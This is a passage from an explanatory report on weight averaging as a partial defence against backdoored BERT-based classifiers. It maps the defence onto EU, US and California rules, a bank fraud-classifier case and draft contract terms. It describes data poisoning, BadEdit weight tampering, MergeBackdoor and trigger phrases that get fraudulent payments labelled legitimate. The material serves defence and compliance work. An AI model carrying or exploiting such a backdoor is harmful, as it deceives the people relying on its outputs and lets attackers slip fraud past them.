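A signature check would catch tampering after release, such as BadEdit's direct changes to the weights, whereas averaging would only dilute those changes. Signatures do not help against poisoned documents that entered the training data months earlier, but averaging might weaken the resulting backdoor, so the two measures complement each other to some extent.

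### When EU law covers a model

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from September, gives both dates. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding but reflects the Commission's official view, according to Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

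The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware or software products, including components sold separately, whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. None of the Act's 51 definitions mentions model weights. The Act defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code", and a file of 110 million numbers isn't obviously code. A supplier who sells only the weights could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply.

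That argument is much weaker if the supplier also provides the program that runs the model. It is weaker still once somebody builds the weights into an app, because the Act's requirements apply to the whole product, including its components. The legislators clearly expected some products to contain AI, since Article 12 covers how the Act applies alongside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

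Whether the company has duties of its own depends on how it uses the averaged classifier:

- If it only sorts its own reviews, it isn't supplying a product to anyone and has no duties as a manufacturer.
- If it sells an app that contains the classifier, the Act covers the app and the classifier inside it.
- If it sells an app that can't do its job without the classifier on the company's server, the Act covers that part of the server's work too.
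- If customers only use the classifier through a website, it generally isn't a product under the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Commission's guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses.

### Due diligence and known vulnerabilities

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components so that they don't compromise the product's security. The Act's introductory recitals list four checks and advise manufacturers to consider one or more of them, depending on the risk. All four make sense for a purchased model, but only the last involves examining its behaviour.

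| Check | What it could reveal about a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Does the component have the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements? | Little, since an honest supplier may not know about the backdoor |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Only how actively the supplier maintains the model |
| Does a public database list vulnerabilities in it? | Backdoors that somebody has already found and registered |
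| Do additional security tests find a problem? | Triggers that the tests cover |

Averaging isn't on this list, and it isn't really a check, because the company learns nothing about the supplier's model by averaging it. It might count as a mitigation, since the Act requires products, where applicable, to reduce the impact of incidents through "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques". The company could describe averaging in the risk assessment that every manufacturer must write, but it would still have to exercise due diligence, and it would need evidence that averaging is an appropriate mitigation. The erratic results with a single reference provide little such evidence.

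The Act also bars manufacturers, where applicable, from selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include a backdoor in a product's model. But the ban doesn't cover a backdoor that nobody has found, so a company that averages a model without scanning it might seem better off than one that scans it and finds something. The Act limits this advantage by requiring manufacturers to test their products' security effectively and regularly.

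If the company finds a working trigger, it must report the vulnerability to the supplier and fix it without delay. Averaging would count as a fix only if it stopped the attack. A trigger that still worked on a third of reviews, for example, would remain an exploitable vulnerability, which the Act defines roughly as one that an attacker could use effectively in practice. If the company developed a fix, it would also have to share the relevant code or documentation with the supplier.

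Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, further details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

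A merged model would be difficult to fix on this timetable. Averaging spreads the supplier's changes across the weights, so the company couldn't correct one faulty line as it might in an ordinary program. The quickest safe response might be to deploy its own reference model until it found a replacement, so it should keep that model ready for use.

### Free models and altered models

Many models a buyer might use as references are free. Under the Act, makers of open-source software generally have no manufacturer's duties if they don't make money from it. Hosting such software on a public platform doesn't by itself count as selling it. The Act assigns lighter duties to "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use.

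These exemptions don't help a company that builds a free model into its own product, because Article 13(5) extends due diligence to free components. If nobody further up the chain has duties, the company has to do all the checking itself. The Act allows the Commission to create voluntary programmes for assessing the security of open-source software, which users and manufacturers could pay for. These could help with popular base models, since thousands of buyers could share one assessment.

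However, it isn't clear which free models would qualify. The Act's definition of open-source software requires openly shared source code, and developers often release a model's weights without the data or code they used to train it.

Averaging can also change who is responsible. A company that sells an averaged model under its own name is its manufacturer. Someone who averages another firm's product and resells it becomes the manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Under the recitals, a security update designed to lower risk isn't normally substantial if the purpose stays the same. The engineer would probably describe averaging as that kind of update, but a regulator might reasonably disagree, because averaging changes nearly every weight and can bring in a backdoor from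 the reference model.

### Selling to the US government

The main US rules on this subject cover what federal agencies buy, so they would affect the company only if it sold its classifier to the government. Agencies used to need a signed form from software producers before using certain third-party software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that producers vouched for themselves on this form.

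The White House budget office ended that requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Russell Vought (2026), called the old process burdensome and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, but it now sets its own assurance policy according to risk. It may keep using the form, and it may require in contracts that a list of software components be provided on request. The memorandum doesn't mention AI, but the budget office's separate memoranda on buying AI systems could add conditions.

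Agencies and their suppliers can also draw on voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI development practices to its general framework for secure software. It is meant for those who build models, those who build systems from them, and buyers. The National Law Review notes that it covers the whole development process, including data sourcing, and highlights the need to protect weights and training data from malicious tampering. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1 (SSDF-AI)* maps the practices to supply-chain measures such as release integrity, records of origin and component lists.

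These practices apply earlier in development than a signature does, and a developer who controls its data sources has a better chance of keeping poisoned data out. But even a careful developer could overlook a few hundred poisoned documents.

NIST also publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them, most recently *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD, this edition pairs each kind of attack with mitigations and their limits, and it covers supply-chain attacks on generative AI. When NIST released an earlier edition, SecurityWeek reported that the agency had warned that no foolproof method existed for protecting AI systems. NIST's guidance would therefore give little support to a buyer who claims that averaging is a complete cure for poisoning.

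The strongest US provisions on model security concern the military. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a security policy for the department's AI within 180 days of 18 December 2025. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress also asked for a review of the department's existing practices by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before that deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as outstanding.

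*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) goes further by ordering the Secretary to write security requirements into contracts with AI suppliers. It explicitly covers model weights, development data and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness, and it lists data poisoning and tampering among the risks. The requirements must be proportionate to the risk, and the Secretary must weigh their benefits against the drawback of slowing AI development.

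The new framework is supposed to extend existing schemes as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets security standards for defence contractors. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended that scheme's move to its second phase. John Tenaglia (2026), who heads the department's contracting policy, cites the suspension in a revision of its purchasing rules. The suspension doesn't repeal Section 1513, but it makes the future of a scheme the framework is meant to extend less certain.

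### What averaging does to the record

The EU, the US budget office and NIST all refer to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components and how they are related. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a machine-readable list that covers at least the top-level dependencies, the components the product uses directly. Manufacturers must give the list to the authorities on request but can decide whether to show it to users. The supplier could therefore comply with the Act without telling the company which base model it used.

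Two common formats for these lists are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a field for a component's ancestors. SPDX 3.0 added dedicated fields for AI models and datasets, and a way to link a model to its training data.

The averaged model has a new hash, even if the supplier's model received a weight of only 0.001, so the supplier's signature doesn't cover the result. The company should check that signature before averaging, keep the supplier's original files and add its own signature to the result. The new signature would identify the company as the maker of the averaged model, but it wouldn't carry over any of the supplier's assurances.

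The new hash also causes a problem if someone later discovers a backdoor in the supplier's model. A public warning would probably identify the model by its name, version or hash. If the company searched for that hash, it would find the stored original but not the averaged model in use. The company would need a record connecting the two to know that its product might still contain part of the backdoor.

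The company should list both parents as components of the averaged model, although one could argue that neither is a component because the finished file contains no exact copy of either. The Act's definition of a bill of materials includes "supply chain relationships", and an investigator would most need to know which models were averaged.

A useful record must therefore list both parent models, their coefficients and the code that combined them. The following example is invented and uses shortened hashes.

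| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Review classifier, averaged version 1.0 |
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…04ab |
| Parent 1 | Supplier's review classifier 2.3, hash 91d0…5f2c, supplier's signature valid on 5 October 2026 |
| Parent 2 | In-house film-review classifier 1.4, hash 2ab8…e719, company's signature valid on 5 October 2026 |
| Shared base model | BERT, company's copy downloaded from Google, hash c463…90dd; for parent 1, according to the supplier |
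| Coefficients | 0.5 for parent 1 and 0.5 for parent 2, for every parameter |
| Labels | 0 = negative and 1 = positive in both parents |
| Code | Averaging script 1.2, hash e05f…31b6, with library versions |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit numbers, parent 1 added first |
| Training data, parent 1 | "Customer reviews", according to the supplier; not available for inspection |
| Training data, parent 2 | Public film reviews, hash 48fa…7d10 |
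| Tests | Scan of parent 1 before averaging; clean accuracy, attack success rates for known triggers, and clean-model floors |
| Signed by | The company, 6 October 2026 |

With this record and the original files, an auditor could recompute the average. The entry for labels is easy to forget but important, because averaging a model that uses 0 for "negative" with one that uses 0 for "positive" would mix up the two answers.

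An outside auditor can check the hashes, coefficients and code in the record, but the reliability of the supplier's statements about its base model and training data depends on its honesty and how well it knows its own data. Averaging the models doesn't make these statements more reliable. The company can't inspect the training that produced half of the averaged model's task vectors, so it can only state this clearly in the record.

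Adding more reference models usually weakens an ordinary backdoor further, but it also makes the merged model's origin harder to document. Each outside model is another parent with its own training data, base model and possible backdoor. If the company averaged its two classifiers with eight from Hugging Face, the record would have to list ten parents, and the company could fully document the training of only one.

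The Cyber Resilience Act generally requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. During that period, each time the supplier corrected its model, the company would have to check the new signature, average the models again, repeat the tests and write a new record.

### Can cleaning replace evidence of origin?

Under these rules, neither averaging nor any other cleaning step can replace evidence about a component's origin. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer might include averaging among the measures in its risk assessment, but it would still have to carry out due diligence on the supplier's model. The NIST guidance treats mitigations as partial.

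The rules don't require a model's complete history either. When the risk is low, one suitable check may be enough for due diligence under the Act, and the bill of materials need only cover top-level dependencies. A manufacturer might therefore comply with the Act while knowing almost nothing about its supplier's training data.

US agencies have even more freedom because the budget office lets them choose the method. An agency could decide that averaging and a few tests were enough for a low-risk classifier. Under the memorandum, the agency's head would be responsible for that decision, and the experimental results would make it hard to defend if the supplier turned out to be dishonest.

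Defence contractors may eventually face stricter demands, because Section 1513 covers both weights and training data. If the Pentagon's framework required contractors to document a model's training data, a contractor that averaged two models would presumably need to do so for both. It couldn't document the data for the supplier's model unless the supplier had agreed to disclose that information.

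## Certification, responsibility and the purchase contract

A company that can't inspect its supplier's training data can't rely on a certificate to rule out a backdoor. To certify a product, an assessor compares it with a written list of requirements and declares that it meets them. The declaration covers only those requirements and that version of the product. If the list requires a supplier to keep records of its data and test for poisoning, the supplier can honestly obtain a certificate for a classifier with a hidden backdoor, because it kept the records, ran the tests and found nothing. No assessor could confirm an added requirement that the product "contains no backdoor", since no set of tests covers every trigger.

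### Poisoning in the EU AI Act

Many of the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. They would affect a lender that bought a credit-scoring model, but not the company with the review classifier, because sorting customer reviews isn't a high-risk use.

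Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning means tampering with pretrained components used in training, so the article covers a copy of BERT that someone has tampered with as well as poisoned documents from a third party. But the measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and the provider doesn't have to prove that no backdoor exists.

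The words "third parties" fit badly when the supplier that plants the backdoor is also the provider, because it isn't a third party to its own system. If the lender is the provider and has bought only a model, the supplier is an outsider, and its backdoor looks much more like the attack the article describes. This is only one reading of the text, and no court has ruled on it because the duty doesn't apply yet.

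Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. Who does the checking depends on the system:

- For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.
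- For AI in products that already need a safety assessment, the provider follows that product's existing procedure, which may involve a notified body.

A lender that asks for the conformity assessment of a credit-scoring system will therefore normally get the supplier's own verdict on itself.

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, later than legislators first planned. The Commission wanted the start to depend on when standards and guidance were available, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

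### European standards for AI security

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard intended for Article 15(5), *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, sent it out for comment in May 2026. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

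The first edition may not reflect those comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, in which case comments are held for the next version.

The draft lists backdoors among the effects of model poisoning. It has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, which events should trigger new tests, how much the tester should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing. It states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

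Averaging would have to fall under one of the draft's five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It does not detect backdoors, and it fits best under "control", which covers measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack. To classify it under "resolve", a provider would presumably need evidence that the backdoor no longer works.

The draft also lets a provider use an alternative when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the substitution. A lender without the supplier's training data could defend averaging on that basis. It would then have to explain why one reference model is enough, since published results with a single reference are erratic.

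The telecommunications standards body ETSI already has a broader standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse it. The standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It defines a developer to include anyone who adapts a model, so a buyer who averages weights has a developer's tasks as well as an operator's.

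Several of its provisions suit a purchased model. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with users. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they pass on, and should test a major update as if it were a new model. ETSI warns that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all. Averaging could count as one of the mitigating controls, but the buyer would still have to meet the other requirements.

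### Does averaging make the buyer the provider?

A lender that buys only the weights and builds its own credit-scoring system around them is the provider from the start, whether or not it averages them with other weights. It is harder to say who the provider is when a lender buys a complete system and replaces its weights with an average.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the rules as amended in July 2026. Another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

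Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Averaging two credit-scoring models keeps the purpose, so it is a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and it affects compliance.

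The supplier could plan for averaging by testing its model in combination with others and setting limits. But it can't test a reference model it has never seen, and a general permission to "merge with suitable models" would be a weak plan. Averaging can also affect compliance, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and security, and averaging changes the accuracy and can bring in a backdoor from the reference. The lender could reasonably argue that compliance is unaffected if the average passes every test that the original passed, but this would be hard to argue before running the tests. CERRE notes that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, so a cautious lender should assume that unplanned averaging counts as one.

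The consequences of a substantial modification are much clearer. The lender takes on all the provider's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment, even if nobody else will use the system. The supplier stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate. According to the AI Act Service Desk, this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Trade secrets remain legally protected, so the lender might still not see the training data.

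If the averaging isn't a substantial modification, the supplier remains the provider and its assessment remains legally valid. But the assessment is weaker evidence than before, because its test results are for weights that the lender no longer runs.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

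### Altering a general-purpose model

Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Llama. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone modifies one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. The guidelines aren't binding, but Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025), expects them to guide enforcement.

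Under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* treats that threshold as the test, whereas *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case judgement with the threshold as a presumption. Averaging takes almost no computing, so it would fall below the threshold, but it could still make the modifier a provider under a case-by-case judgement.

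Averaging two models with eight billion parameters each takes about 16 billion additions and halvings. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, among other conditions, so the threshold of one third of the training compute is at least 3 × 10²² operations. That minimum is about two trillion times the computing needed for averaging. Even if a regulator also counted the reference model's fine-tuning, most buyers would stay far below the threshold.

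So under the compute test, a buyer who averages general-purpose models will almost never become their provider. The test is a poor guide to whether the model has changed in a way that matters for security, since an attack such as BadEdit also needs very little computing. BERT took far less than 10²³ operations to train, so these rules don't apply to the review classifier. A buyer they don't cover can still be the provider of a high-risk system, which has a separate set of duties.

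### Who may audit in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on independent assessment of AI. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and selection criteria for these auditors.

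Almost anyone can be an AI auditor under this law, including an individual, a university or a company, as long as they audit on behalf of somebody else. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system or model. An organisation that wants recognition proposes its own benchmarks and methods. It may charge the firm it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

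According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing models. The final law has no such commission and no technical test for backdoors. Two recognised organisations could therefore examine the same averaged model differently, one with trigger inversion and the other by reviewing the paperwork.

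The companion law creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the firm they are auditing, and they must give it a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's rules. A security firm that only searches a model for triggers might not need to register, because its work is a covered audit only if state law requires the controls it examines.

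SB 813 doesn't require anyone to be audited. If an AI system causes harm and the victim sues, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive, so a buyer with a favourable report would have some evidence of care but no immunity. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any system.

### A bank buys a fraud classifier

Suppose a European bank buys a classifier that reads the text attached to a payment, such as the payer's note, and labels the payment "fraud" or "legitimate". The supplier fine-tuned it from BERT. The bank has its own classifier with the same base and averages the two with equal weights. An attacker would want a trigger phrase that makes the model label a fraudulent payment "legitimate".

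This purchase probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The bank therefore doesn't need a conformity assessment, and its supplier has no duty under Article 25 to sign a written agreement or to cooperate. The bank can still follow the ETSI standard and the draft prEN 18282, which can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk.

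If the bank began using the fraud score to turn down loan applicants, the system would become high-risk and the bank would become its provider, whether or not it had averaged the networks. If the supplier had clearly ruled out such a change, it wouldn't have to help the bank.

For example, the bank's own classifier might catch 80% of past frauds and the averaged model 86%, with the same number of false alarms. These figures are invented, but a bank would have real ones to file, along with the following evidence.

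| Evidence on file | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Supplier's signature and the hash of the delivered model | The bank received the file that the supplier signed |
| Averaging record, script and both original models | The deployed weights are the equal average of those two models |
| Supplier's statement about its training data | The supplier has committed itself to this account |
| Bank's own training records | The bank knows what went into its own fine-tuning |
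| Scan of the supplier's model before averaging | This scanner raised no alarm |
| Accuracy of both models and the average on past payments | The average catches more fraud than the bank's own model on payments like these |
| Tests with published triggers, compared with the clean-model floor | These triggers have no measurable extra effect in the forms tested |
| Trial with a backdoor that the bank planted in a copy of its own model | Averaging weakens this kind of backdoor by the measured amount |
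| Independent auditor's report | The bank followed its stated procedure |

Even together, the items in the table do not support the claim that no phrase would get a fraudulent payment past the classifier. The bank could not sign a statement making that claim even if it added a hundred more triggers to its tests.

### Terms for the contract

The law does little to protect the bank here, so most of its protection has to come from the contract. The terms below are plain-language drafts that a lawyer would have to adapt.

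> The supplier will list every dataset it used for fine-tuning, with the source and the date it obtained the data. It will also give the bank a random 1% of the training examples.

ETSI requires developers to document where they got public training data and recommends recording the date too, so that they can later check whether a reported poisoning affected them. The sample may be even more useful, because it would allow guided module substitution, which disabled backdoors far better than plain averaging in Tong and colleagues' tests. Payment data is confidential, so the supplier may refuse to hand it over, in which case an auditor could run the method on the supplier's premises.

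> The supplier will name its base model and the source of that model. It will hand over the base model, its hash and every checkpoint saved during fine-tuning, with dates.

If the hash doesn't match Google's release, the supplier may have started from a tampered copy or from another version. The bank can also use the base model to measure how far each classifier has moved from it, which affects how well averaging works. The checkpoints are useful mainly if the poisoning happened late in training. The supplier may not keep any, so the bank should ask for them before training starts.

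> The bank may average the model with other models. Whoever changes the weights will repeat the agreed tests before using or delivering the new version, and will send the other party the results. The supplier will report any suspected poisoning within 24 hours.

The contract should list the test data, the triggers and the pass marks. Without pass marks, the parties could argue about whether a success rate five points above the floor is a failure. The contract also needs to grant the right to average explicitly, since a licence may forbid altering the model.

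> The supplier has not planted any behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, and knows of none. If the model contains such behaviour when delivered, the supplier will pay for the bank's resulting losses, up to an agreed limit, even if the supplier was not at fault.

An honest supplier can sign the statement about what it did and knows, but it can't truthfully promise that no backdoor exists, because a few hundred poisoned documents may have slipped into its data. The promise to pay avoids this problem by settling in advance who bears the cost. The supplier will probably charge more in return, and the promise protects the buyer only as far as the supplier is able to pay.

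> Averaging does not release the supplier from its promise. The supplier remains liable if the trigger works on the model as delivered, or if it works on the average but stops working when a clean model replaces the supplier's model in that average.

This term deals with a drawback of averaging, which is that a supplier's standard terms may exclude any product the customer has altered. Under such terms, the bank would lose its claim for compensation by averaging, even though doing so might only partly weaken the backdoor.

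Testing the delivered model is simple if the bank has kept the file. The replacement test is for attacks such as MergeBackdoor, in which models seem harmless until someone merges them. In that attack, the bank's own model might be the other half of the backdoor, so the test doesn't prove guilt. If the trigger still works after the replacement, the cause may be the bank's model or a weakness in BERT itself, and the bank should expect to bear that loss.

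### Whether to record averaging as a safeguard

It is reasonable to record averaging as one step in reducing risk. It takes seconds, an auditor can reproduce it exactly, and it usually weakens backdoors whose makers didn't expect it. It also gives some protection against the realistic danger of an honest supplier with poisoned data, without needing the supplier's help. Leaving the step out of the records would be a mistake, because an investigator would then find weights that match neither original model.

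The danger is that a manager who reads "model sanitised by weight averaging" in the record may reasonably conclude that the backdoor problem is solved and cancel the scan or the manual checks on large payments. A customer or regulator could make the same mistake after reading a certificate. Fraudsters can also try more than once. If a weakened trigger works on 30% of payments and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends five has an 83% chance of getting at least one through.

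On balance, the bank should record the averaging, but its decision to deploy shouldn't depend on it. It can check this by assuming that averaging left the backdoor intact. Out of 1,000 ordinary frauds, the bank's own model misses 200 and the averaged model misses 140, so the averaged model catches 60 more. In the worst case, the trigger always works on the averaged model, while the bank's own model would have missed only 20% of the same payments. Each triggered fraud then adds 0.8 expected misses, so 75 triggered frauds cancel the gain.

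That would be a comfortable margin if triggered frauds were the same size as ordinary ones. An attacker with a working trigger would more likely use it on large payments, and at ten times the usual amount, about eight triggered frauds would be enough. The bank can limit this loss by having a person check every payment above a certain amount, however the classifier labels it. This protects the bank even against a trigger nobody has found, and it would probably help more than a second or third reference model.

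The entry in the bank's records could then read: "We averaged the supplier's model with our own in equal parts. This may weaken a backdoor. We list the triggers we tested with their results, and we don't know whether other triggers work. Staff must still check large payments."
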